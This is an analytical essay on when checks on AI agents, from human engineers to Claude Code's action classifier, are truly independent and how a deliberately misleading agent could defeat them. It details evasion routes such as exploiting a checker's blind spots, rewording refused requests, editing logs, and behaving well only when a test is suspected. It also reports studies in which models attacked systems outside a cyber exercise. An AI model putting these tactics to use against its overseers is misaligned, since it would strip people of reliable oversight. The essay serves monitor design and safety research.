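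Adding readers can even make the majority verdict less accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of reports are sound, and each reader judges 90 per cent of the sound reports and 40 per cent of the misleading ones correctly. A single reader is right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60 per cent of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the report is misleading. A careless individual may miss the misleading part and so reach the right answer. *Jury Theorems*, a later survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera recording. Jurors will rarely reach the right verdict, except perhaps when they have not paid attention to the evidence.

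If all five engineers, rather than a majority, must approve the deletion of the backup, one refusal is enough to save it. But suppose they see only the agent's message, which is the same whether or not the files are duplicates, and each independently refuses 20 per cent of such requests. The probability that at least one refuses is then 67 per cent, whether the files are duplicates or not. The extra engineers make the check stricter but no better at telling a last backup from a spare copy. An engineer who tried to restore the database from the supposed other copy would help more than four more engineers reading the message.

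### Defining separation by intervention

An agent's statements and an engineer's verdicts can be correlated even if the agent has no influence on the engineer, because if both are competent, both will respond to whether the files exist elsewhere. To find out whether the agent influenced the engineer, one has to ask whether the verdicts would change if somebody changed only the statements.

Observing a variable is different from intervening on it. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, but pushing the mercury down by hand would not cause one. In a causal graph, an intervention sets one variable from outside and removes the arrows that normally lead into it. Any effects that remain must come from that variable.

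A checker is causally separate from an AI if changing what the AI says, with the action and the world held fixed, would not change the checker's verdict. In the backup example, the check is not separate if the engineer would approve the delete command when the AI says "These files are duplicates" but refuse the same command, with the same contents on every disk, when the AI says "I have not checked whether copies exist" or says nothing. The definition holds the action and the world fixed because the engineer is supposed to respond to the action, and an engineer who looked at the disks should reach a different verdict if their contents were different.

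The important question is whether the AI influences the evidence, and the verdict is only an indirect sign of this. A colleague who approves everything unread would give the same verdict whatever the AI wrote, even if the AI had supplied every document. In that case, one has to check directly whether the documents would have been different if the AI had acted differently.

A company could run the experiment by sending the same requests to two randomly chosen groups of engineers and showing the agent's account to only one group. A large difference in approval rates would show that the account affects approvals. Equal rates would be weaker evidence of separation, because the account might persuade some engineers and make others suspicious.

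A little influence also need not ruin a group's judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model by Boland and colleagues in which each voter follows an opinion leader with a certain probability and otherwise judges independently. If an independent voter is right with probability p, the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.8, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. Above it, the majority of a large group is right only when the leader is. If the leader is an AI whose recommendation everyone reads, the group's reliability depends heavily on how often people defer to it, which experiments on people who read AI advice would need to measure.

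### How an AI can reach its checker

An AI's influence on a checker can take at least five paths, and closing one of them leaves the others open:

- The AI supplies facts. The statement that the files are duplicates is the obvious example, but a table of file sizes that the agent compiled belongs here too.
- It selects facts. The agent might truthfully report that 9,000 file names match those on another disk and leave out that the contents of 40 files differ.
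- It frames the question. "Remove redundant files?" and "Delete the folder named customer-backup?" can refer to the same command, but the engineer is likely to look harder at a folder with "backup" in its name.
- It determines the order of presentation. A request may arrive on its own or after dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic found that its testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so an agent that decides when to ask can affect the answer without changing a word.
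- It affects the tools and logs that the checker uses. The engineer may ignore the agent's message entirely and run a comparison script, but if the agent wrote the script, or can edit the log that the script reads, the result is not separate evidence.

The path through tools and logs is the easiest to overlook, because an engineer who consults them has made a real effort to check. It is also hard to close completely when an agent does most of the work on a system, because the agent will have written or changed much of what the engineer could consult.

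### Separation and correlation come apart

Causal separation does not ensure uncorrelated errors. Suppose two engineers who have never met learned from the same textbook that files with the same name, size and date are copies of each other. If each examines the disks alone, they are causally separate, because neither can affect the other's verdict. Yet both will be wrong about the same folders, where files match in name, size and date but differ in content. The same can happen with an AI and a person if the AI's training data included the textbook the person learned from. Keeping them apart would not prevent these shared errors, because the textbook influenced both long before the request.

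Errors can also be uncorrelated without any causal separation, if two influences cancel. Suppose an engineer errs on 20 per cent of the requests that the agent gets right. When the agent is wrong, it tends to write long justifications. The false reasons in them raise the engineer's error rate by 10 percentage points, but their unusual length makes the engineer look more closely, which lowers it by 10. The engineer therefore still errs on 20 per cent of requests, and the correlation is zero even though the agent's words influence the engineer. If a new version of the agent gave the same false reasons in fewer words, the engineer's error rate on the agent's mistakes would rise to 30 per cent.

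Researchers who infer causes from correlations usually assume that influences do not cancel exactly, which the philosopher Papineau and others call the Faithfulness Condition. This assumption is often sensible in nature, where an exact balance would be a coincidence, but it is less safe for a check that someone has tuned. If a company adjusts its training and warning messages until its engineers' errors no longer correlate with the agent's, the influences may be cancelling out, and the company would have no reason to expect that to continue after the next update.

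### Sensors that work on different physical principles

Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that several independent sources of scientific evidence are valuable because they control for the likely errors of each way of producing data. The American system for detecting a missile attack relies on such sources. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how satellites first detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor, and ground-based radars track the missile as a physical object minutes later. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), two different information sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike.

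Using sensors that rely on different physical principles mainly serves to make their errors less correlated. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 military instruction that lists the aurora and solar glare among the things operators may have to distinguish from a launch. Glare that causes a false detection by an infrared sensor will not look like a solid object on radar. In October 1979, a radar produced a false launch report from an old rocket body in low orbit, which presumably had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

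Good sensors are not enough if their data pass through shared equipment. In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed false data into the warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analyses the sensors' signals. The National Security Archive recounts that the information appeared at the same time on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The matching screens did nothing to confirm an attack, because they all showed the output of one computer. Checking the satellites did help. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), none of them showed any launches.

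Seven months later, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began replacing some zeros in its messages with twos. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the command also received data directly from the satellites and from a radar built to detect such missiles, and these showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. They noticed that the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

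Before the incident, the duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Afterward, the officer was to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. Similarly, an engineer could compare an agent's summary with the storage provider's own records.

Combining sensor data by computer can undo this arrangement. Richter and Tom warn that if software fuses the signals into a single result, operators may no longer be able to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor. They argue that Chinese research on such fusion could weaken any two-source rule that China has, although they admit that outsiders cannot tell with confidence whether it has one. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails, but anyone who sees only the fused result has one source, regardless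 of how many sensors contributed to it.

Consulting a second source also takes time. Hayes notes that, for missiles with short flight times, American commanders in the field accept more false warnings to get faster ones, but an engineer deciding whether to delete a backup can normally wait.

### A classifier that does not read the agent's reasons

The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code, which blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, comes close to causal separation by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier, itself a Claude model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent wants to carry out. Software removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of the tool calls, and the results of earlier calls.

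Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. The aim is to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic also removes the tool results because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. If the agent tries to follow a planted instruction to send the user's passwords to some web address, the classifier will not have read the instruction, but it can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it.

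On Anthropic's test set of "overeager" actions, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, the classifier did better without the agent's messages and the tool results than with them. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The comparison does not separate these two explanations, so some of the improvement may come from brevity alone. A version that received only the tool calls missed even fewer harmful actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The user's messages are therefore worth including as evidence of what the user wants.

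The main loss is information about where the details in the agent's commands came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent issues a command to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name by querying the system or made it up. In the backup example, the classifier would receive the command to delete the folder but not the results of any comparison the agent had run.

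Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information, but not the agent's account. The classifier now receives a code repository's current status before any command that could discard unsaved changes. It also receives information on whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. Anthropic attributes the classifier's improvement on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks mainly to such additional context. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

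Some kinds of error remained despite the separation. In the original tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, but it missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17 per cent). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Hiding the agent's reasons from the classifier cannot prevent this mistake, because the user's own words are ambiguous.

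The separation is also incomplete. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any request in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier examine the task when it is delegated, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice. A similar problem could arise through the user: if an agent assures the user that a folder is redundant and the user types "fine, delete it", the classifier will receive a genuine permission that rests on the agent's claim.

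## Robustness against a source that tries to mislead

An honest agent wrongly tells a user that a folder is redundant only when it is mistaken. An agent that wanted the folder gone could make the same claim every time, and reword it if the user hesitated. The check's failure rate would then depend on what the agent chooses to do.

### The worst-case miss rate

Let s be a strategy, meaning everything a source says and does to get an action approved, and let m(s) be the share of harmful actions that the check misses when the source follows s. If S is the set of strategies within the source's powers, then

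worst-case miss rate = the maximum of m(s) over all s in S.

A check is robust if this number is low. An ordinary miss rate is an average of the same m(s), weighted by how often each strategy occurs.

The two can be far apart. Suppose an agent could word a harmful request in twenty ways. The engineer always refuses nineteen of them but always approves the twentieth, which presents the deletion as something the engineer asked for last week. If the agent picks its wording at random, the miss rate is 5 per cent. If it has learned which wording works, the miss rate is 100 per cent, although the engineer is exactly as careful as before. (As with any miss rate, the figure means little without one for false blocks.)

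Security engineers have worked with this difference for decades. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish whom they are dealing with. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet experts kept publishing faulty ones, because an opponent may control the network and alter messages at will. Such a network behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham call it Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that a program for Murphy's computer has to survive random faults, while a program for Satan's has to survive an intelligent adversary who keeps looking for the worst possible failure.

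One of their examples concerns a large British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could work while the mainframe was busy overnight. Because nothing linked the PIN to the account number, a criminal with a card-writing machine put another customer's account number on his own card and withdrew that customer's money with his own PIN. Random damage to cards would rarely have exposed the flaw, since a scrambled strip rarely contains someone else's valid account number. Years of trouble-free service would therefore have been good evidence that the system could handle accidental damage, but almost no evidence that it was secure against fraud.

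Careful people can overlook such flaws for a long time. Anderson and Needham report that an error in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and an error in a protocol Needham had helped design went unnoticed for seventeen.

### The powers of the source

Anderson and Needham advise designers to be explicit about their assumptions and goals. For a veto, the most important assumption is what the source can do. No check is robust against a source that can press "approve" itself. If the source has no choice about what it says or does, the check's worst-case miss rate equals its ordinary one. Calling a veto robust is therefore meaningless until someone states what the source can do. The American standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

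The agent's knowledge of the check matters because spot checks work only on a source that cannot predict them. Its access determines which of the paths described earlier it can take to the engineer's evidence.

The number of attempts can matter more than either. Suppose the engineer misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. If a refusal is final, the agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With three attempts it succeeds 27 per cent of the time, and with twenty, 88 per cent. Anthropic limits attempts in Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

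An agent that adapts gains more from each attempt. In the example of the twenty wordings, an agent that chooses at random every time has a 64 per cent chance of finding the successful one within twenty tries, while an agent that never repeats a failed wording is certain to find it. If the engineer also explains each refusal, a misleading agent can use the explanation to correct its story, just as an honest agent can use it to correct its request.

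### Cheap talk and a yes-or-no decision

Economists model a self-interested informant as the sender in a game. The sender knows the facts, and a receiver has to act. In the simplest version, cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the case where the sender's information is a single number, such as the amount of disk space that can safely be freed. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the number. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

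A veto allows much less communication, because there are only two outcomes and a misleading source always wants the same one. If saying "These files are duplicates" raised the chance of approval, the agent would say it about every folder, and the statement would carry no information. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, notes that the receiver might as well ignore such a sender unless the receiver can check something or the sender can commit to a reporting rule in advance.

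Suppose that only 30 per cent of an agent's proposals are safe, and that the engineer approves anything at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. If the agent's account is cheap talk, the engineer should disregard it and refuse everything. The miss rate is then zero, but the engineer blocks every safe proposal, which is a real loss if the agent is honest. When sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). The engineer's difficulty is that honest and misleading agents may send identical messages.

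### The prosecutor's problem as a veto

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a sender who must report truthfully but can choose what to investigate. In its main example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law disclose the full results. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose.

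An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to the conviction of 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

The same numbers work for a veto if "safe" replaces "guilty" and approval replaces conviction. An AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 300 are safe. It chooses the tests for each proposal but cannot falsify the results, and the engineer knows how it chooses. The AI chooses tests that all 300 safe proposals pass and that 300 of the 700 harmful ones also pass, perhaps because the tests compare the names and sizes of files but not their contents. A proposal that passes has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The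 engineer approves all 600 that pass, including 300 of the 700 harmful proposals, which is a miss rate of 43 per cent.

The AI cannot do better than this, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of proposals that are safe and t the engineer's threshold. If the engineer calculates the probabilities correctly, at least a share t of the approved proposals must be safe. No more than p of all proposals can be both safe and approved, so the engineer approves at most p/t in total, and

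harmful approvals ≤ p(1 − t)/t,

as a share of all proposals. Dividing by 1 − p gives the worst-case miss rate. With p at 30 per cent, the results for several thresholds are as follows:

| Threshold for approval | Approved out of 1,000 | Harmful approvals | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 42.9% |
| 80% | 375 | 75 | 10.7% |
| 95% | 316 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 303 | 3 | 0.4% |

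Raising the threshold from 50 to 95 per cent cuts harmful approvals from 30 per cent of all proposals to about 1.6 per cent. It blocks no safe proposals, because a strict engineer forces the AI to choose more revealing tests to get anything approved. In practice, a revealing enough test may not exist or may cost too much, and a strict threshold would then block safe proposals too.

The bound also depends on how many proposals are safe to begin with. In the earlier example of the engineer's year, 980 of 1,000 requests were harmless. An engineer with a 95 per cent threshold would approve all 1,000 unread, since any request is already 98 per cent likely to be harmless. The AI could run uninformative tests and still get all 20 harmful requests approved. A threshold of 99 per cent would let through about 10 of the 20, and a threshold of 99.9 per cent would let through about one. To keep the same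 worst-case miss rate, the engineer therefore needs a higher threshold for an agent with a better general record.

At the 50 per cent threshold, the AI's reports do not increase the number of correct decisions the engineer makes. The engineer decides correctly in 700 of the 1,000 cases, by approving 300 safe proposals and refusing 400 harmful ones, but would also be correct in 700 cases by refusing everything unread. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the analysis to a human who has to guess many yes-or-no facts while an AI wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. If the facts are statistically independent and the AI designs its reports optimally for itself, the human again does no better than without them. If the facts are related, the human may gain, but never gets more than one and a half times as many right as without the reports.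 In an example with six facts, the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26. Despite the word "guarantees" in the title, these figures are upper limits on the human's gain and do not mean that the human will gain anything.

### Mistaking a strategic reporter for an honest one

The bound on harmful approvals assumes that the engineer knows how the AI chooses its reports. If the engineer instead believes that the AI tests every proposal thoroughly and reports "safe" only when the proposal is safe, an AI that always reports "safe" will get all 1,000 proposals approved, including the 700 harmful ones. The worst-case miss rate is then 100 per cent. Raising the approval threshold from 50 to 99.9 per cent doesn't lower this rate, because a report that the engineer believes is honest meets either threshold.

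Suspicion of a source helps only if it is strong enough to change the decision. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an institution, such as a central bank, that follows its official reporting rule with some probability and otherwise publishes whatever an interested party wants. The audience cannot tell which has happened. Similarly, an engineer might think that the agent is probably honest but may be one that always reports "safe". If 30 per cent of proposals are safe and the engineer must be 95 per cent sure that a proposal is safe before approving it, the engineer should act on the report only if the agent is at least 97.7 per cent likely to be honest. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure of the agent's honesty will therefore approve everything that it calls safe. This policy may be sensible on average over many agents, but the miss rate is 100 per cent for the one agent in a hundred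 that is misleading.

Monitoring the totals may not expose the deception. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can secretly switch to a different reporting rule as long as the overall mix of messages stays the same. In the veto example, the engineer expects 600 of 1,000 proposals to come with a report that they passed. An agent that wanted to do harm, rather than just win approval, could attach this report to 600 of the 700 harmful proposals and report that the rest, including all the safe ones, had failed. The totals would be as expected, but the miss rate would be 86 per cent.

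*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example that works in the same way. Records show that a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients. An AI receives a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The treatment helps everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, but the AI reports that it helps two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller. The report agrees with the records, since two thirds of 60 is 40, yet a person who relies on it will treat the larger group and leave the smaller one untreated.

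Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI can influence. Suppose the records show that only 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest. Whatever the AI reports, it can then cause at most 1 per cent of patients to be treated wrongly. But an honest AI can improve the decision only for that same 1 per cent.

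Even knowing exactly how reliable each report is may not protect the engineer. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, considers a receiver who knows this but wrongly treats the reports as independent. In their example, two states of the world are equally likely, the receiver must be two-thirds sure of a state before acting on it, and a hostile sender tries to make the receiver act on the wrong one. The sender succeeds one third of the time with one report, half the time with three, two thirds of the time with ten, and almost always with enough reports.

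The version with ten reports adapts easily to a veto. Each report is correct 60 per cent of the time. When a proposal is harmful, the sender makes six of the ten reports read "safe" with a probability of two thirds, and makes none read "safe" the rest of the time. The engineer, treating the reports as independent, takes a proposal with six "safe" reports to be 69 per cent likely to be safe and approves it. An engineer who knew the whole scheme would never make a mistake, because a proposal with exactly six "safe" reports is always harmful.

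### When the checker can verify only part

An engineer with some evidence from outside the AI's control is better off, even without time to verify everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses a speaker who wants a request accepted whatever the facts are, and a listener who can verify at most one of two relevant facts. Suppose a deletion is safe only if a copy exists on another disk and that copy can be restored. The engineer has time to verify only one of these conditions, and the agent will claim that both are met whether or not they are.

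Consider three kinds of request: those where both claims are true, those where only the first is, and those where only the second is. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule the engineer might adopt, the probabilities of a wrong decision on these three kinds add up to at least 1. They call this the L-principle. It holds because an agent with one true claim can repeat word for word what an agent with two true claims would say. If the engineer responds by verifying one claim, a request where only that claim is true gets through. Refusing without verifying anything blocks a safe deletion, and approving without verifying anything is worse because it lets both kinds of half-true request through.

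The engineer can achieve the minimum by tossing a coin to choose which claim to verify. A request with one false claim then gets through half the time, one with two false claims never does, and a safe one always does. The worst-case miss rate is 50 per cent, however persuasive the agent is, but only if the agent cannot predict the toss. If it can, it will submit requests whose false claim the engineer will not verify, and the worst-case miss rate rises to 100 per cent. The protection also weakens as the number of claims grows. If one of ten claims is false, a single random check misses it 90 per cent of the time.

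The agent's choice of evidence can also be informative. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the facts are two scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if they add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and verifies one score makes the wrong decision in at least a quarter of cases. A listener who asks the speaker to name a score of at least two thirds, and then verifies it, is wrong in a sixth of cases, and no other rule does better.

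For problems with two facts, the best rule errs in at most a third of cases. This limit doesn't guarantee robustness, because it counts misses and false blocks together and averages over all requests. For instance, when safe requests are rare, the listener can meet the limit by refusing everything.

Real verification is often unreliable as well as partial. Silva asks when a receiver with imperfect evidence gains from listening to the sender. Listening doesn't help if every good case differs from every bad case in the same way, for example by tending to score higher on a single test. It can help if good cases differ from bad ones in different ways. A firm might let a worker choose whether to be judged on technical or social skills, because a worker who is good at one of these has a reason to choose it. Similarly, an engineer could ask the agent to name the test that would show a particular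 deletion to be safe. The agent has to choose before it knows what the engineer's evidence will show, or the engineer gains nothing by asking. Interactive proofs, a technique from computer science, develop this combination of claims and unpredictable checks much further.

### What red-teaming can establish

A company can test robustness by red-teaming, which means asking people to play the misleading source. They try some of the strategies in S. The miss rate under the most successful one they find is a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, because strategies they didn't try may work better.

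Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes such a test of the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic recommendations for each weakness it found. As mentioned earlier, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Both figures are averages over the attacks that Apollo happened to build, not worst-case miss rates. An AI that could recognise and repeat one of the successful attacks would face a far weaker check than 7 per cent suggests. The figures show that the classifier became harder to defeat for attackers with roughly Apollo's methods and resources, but the most effective attack may still work, so the worst case may be no better. The improvement is valuable but may not last. Apollo expects to repeat such campaigns when developers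 release new versions of a monitor or when AI models become more dangerous.

A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is limited evidence of robustness. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in material the agent reads could make it harm the user. Each of 72 scenarios was run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested with the classifier switched on. But ten runs of one scenario provide little evidence about other scenarios. If the 72 were a random sample from a larger collection, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 4 per cent of the collection would succeed. This inference does not extend to attacks of a different kind. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model and were not adapted to the ones tested. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports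 that less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, a security researcher described an attack from outside the set that had worked in three of five runs against one of the same models.

An upper bound on the worst-case miss rate has to come from an argument about what the source cannot do. The 50 per cent bound for the coin toss and Fudenberg and Liang's limit of 1 per cent of patients both come from such arguments. For cryptographic protocols, Anderson and Needham describe formal logics for deriving what each party is entitled to believe after each message. People found many flaws with these logics, but the logics could not handle every protocol, and their conclusions were only as good as the assumptions they started from.

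Designers can also have the check block some actions regardless of the justification given. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block "hard denies", such as sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, even if the user appears to have asked for the action. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the classifier follows this rule, a misleading agent can't use an excuse to get the action approved. The agent might still disguise the action so that the classifier fails to recognise it, and the rule doesn't limit how often that could succeed.

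## How a misleading source defeats a check with uncorrelated errors and separate sources

Suppose an engineer's errors are uncorrelated with an agent's, and the agent has never touched the engineer's evidence. Most people would call this engineer independent, and against the agent's honest mistakes the engineer is a good safeguard. Against an agent that wants its action approved, the same two properties offer much less protection. The argument for this has five steps:

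1. People measure the correlation between an AI's errors and a checker's on cases where the AI was trying to do its task properly.
2. A checker who ever misses a harmful action has a blind spot.
3. A misleading source does whatever it can to win approval. It may choose actions from the blind spot, behave differently while someone is measuring it, or tamper with sources the checker believes to be separate.
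4. Uncorrelated errors and apparently separate sources leave at least one of these routes open.
5. So a check can have both properties and still have a high worst-case miss rate.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion will probably reject the fourth step, since the other steps are nearly definitions. The argument requires only one route to be open, but each route needs a different defence.

### Choosing actions from the blind spot

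Suppose the engineer misses 5 per cent of harmful actions, and the company has measured this same rate on both the agent's accidental errors and errors the company planted. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore 1.

Now suppose the agent wants to do damage and has 1,000 harmful actions to choose from. The engineer would approve 50 of them and refuse 950. The agent correctly expects approval for 40 of the 50 (80 per cent) and wrongly expects it for 95 of the 950 (10 per cent). If it picks at random from these 135 actions, the engineer misses 40/135 of its picks, or about 30 per cent. An agent with perfect knowledge would pick only from the 50, and the engineer would miss every pick. The correlation measured on honest errors is still zero, because those errors have not changed.

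In terms of odds, the calculation is a single multiplication. For a random harmful action, the odds of a miss are 1 to 19. The agent is eight times as likely to pick out an action inside the blind spot (80 per cent) as one outside it (10 per cent), so the odds for its picks are 8 to 19. Other levels of knowledge give the following results:

| Share of the blind spot recognised | Share of other harmful actions wrongly included | Miss rate on the agent's picks |
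|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The agent benefits a great deal from making fewer wrong guesses, but hardly at all from recognising more of the blind spot. An agent with one harmful aim needs only one action that it is sure about, so it can overlook the other 49.

The engineer's ordinary accuracy still matters. If the engineer missed only 1 per cent of harmful actions, the agent that recognises 80 per cent of the blind spot would get 7.5 per cent of its picks approved instead of 30 per cent. Against an agent with perfect knowledge, however, a smaller blind spot helps only if it contains nothing the agent could use.

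The covariance formula doesn't account for any of this, because it averages over a given mix of cases, and a misleading agent chooses its own mix. If the company could examine every harmful action the agent chose deliberately, it would find a ratio of about 6 (30 per cent divided by 5 per cent). But it would first have to identify the harmful actions the engineer approved, and these may not be recognised as harmful until the damage appears.

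The AI may not know where the blind spots are, in which case it gains nothing by choosing, as the first row of the table shows. However, it can learn a good deal about them from harmless requests. After submitting hundreds of these, it may notice that the engineer examines large folders and approves small ones within seconds.

When the checker is another AI model, an agent could try out its requests on a related model first, since Ghanem notes that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others of the same lineage. Ghanem also cites tests in which trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict on whether code was vulnerable in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in one case in four. Newer models may be steadier than GPT-4, but if a checker's verdict depends on names, an agent can keep changing the names in a rejected request and resubmitting it.

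Uncorrelated errors do provide some protection here. An agent that makes the same mistakes as its checker can use its own judgement to predict what the checker will approve. If their mistakes differ, the agent has to learn this by watching the checker, which takes longer and may attract attention.

### Detection and random checks

If an agent's picks succeed 30 per cent of the time and the company would shut it down after a single refusal, an agent that needs three harmful approvals has a less than 3 per cent chance of getting them. The threat of detection is therefore a strong defence, but only if the company recognises a refused request as an attempt to do harm and not as an honest mistake.

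The threat of being shut down also gives the agent a reason to wait for a harmful action it is more certain will pass the check. The company would then receive fewer harmful requests but miss a larger share of them. That may be an improvement, since the total harm can fall even as the miss rate rises.

Some evidence suggests that models take their chances of success into account. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they attacked people or software outside the exercise. When they held back, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly cited harm or the limits of the task in their reasoning, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A model that stops only because of an obstacle will presumably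 go ahead where there isn't one, including in any blind spot it knows about in the check.

Randomising the check makes the agent's knowledge less useful. Suppose ten engineers each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions, their misses overlap only by chance, and the company draws lots to decide who reviews each request. Among 1,000 harmful actions, there would on average be only about one that at least four of the engineers would miss. An agent that knew every engineer's weaknesses but could not predict the draw would choose that action, which would get through about 40 per cent of the time, rather than the 100 per cent possible if the agent knew who would review it.

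This is a benefit of uncorrelated errors, although the errors are those of the different engineers. If all ten had the same blind spot, drawing lots would achieve nothing. The benefit also shrinks if the agent can resubmit a refused request and the company draws again, because an action with a 40 per cent chance of approval on each attempt has a 78 per cent chance of being approved within three.

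### Behaving differently under measurement

A company has to observe an AI to measure its errors, and an AI that can tell when it is being observed may behave differently. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Suppose the agent picks from the engineer's blind spot only when it believes the work is real, and otherwise makes only accidental errors. If it recognises every test, the company will measure a miss rate of 5 per cent and a ratio of exactly 1. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the measured miss rate will be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in real use. In a test with 200 harmful requests, the company would see about 15 misses instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

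Tests of recent models show how hard it is to allow for this. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Opus 5.5 never tried. Anthropic's models appear to have improved greatly within a few months.

But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct, both during the runs and when asked afterwards. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs and correctly identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked. So Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say with confidence whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test.

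A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that its conduct is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. A test could then exaggerate the danger rather than understate it, because a model that thinks nobody real is involved may do things it would not do to a real person. Models also sometimes suspect a simulation when the work is real. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, reports a simulation awareness rate of 0.76 per cent in the company's own internal traffic.

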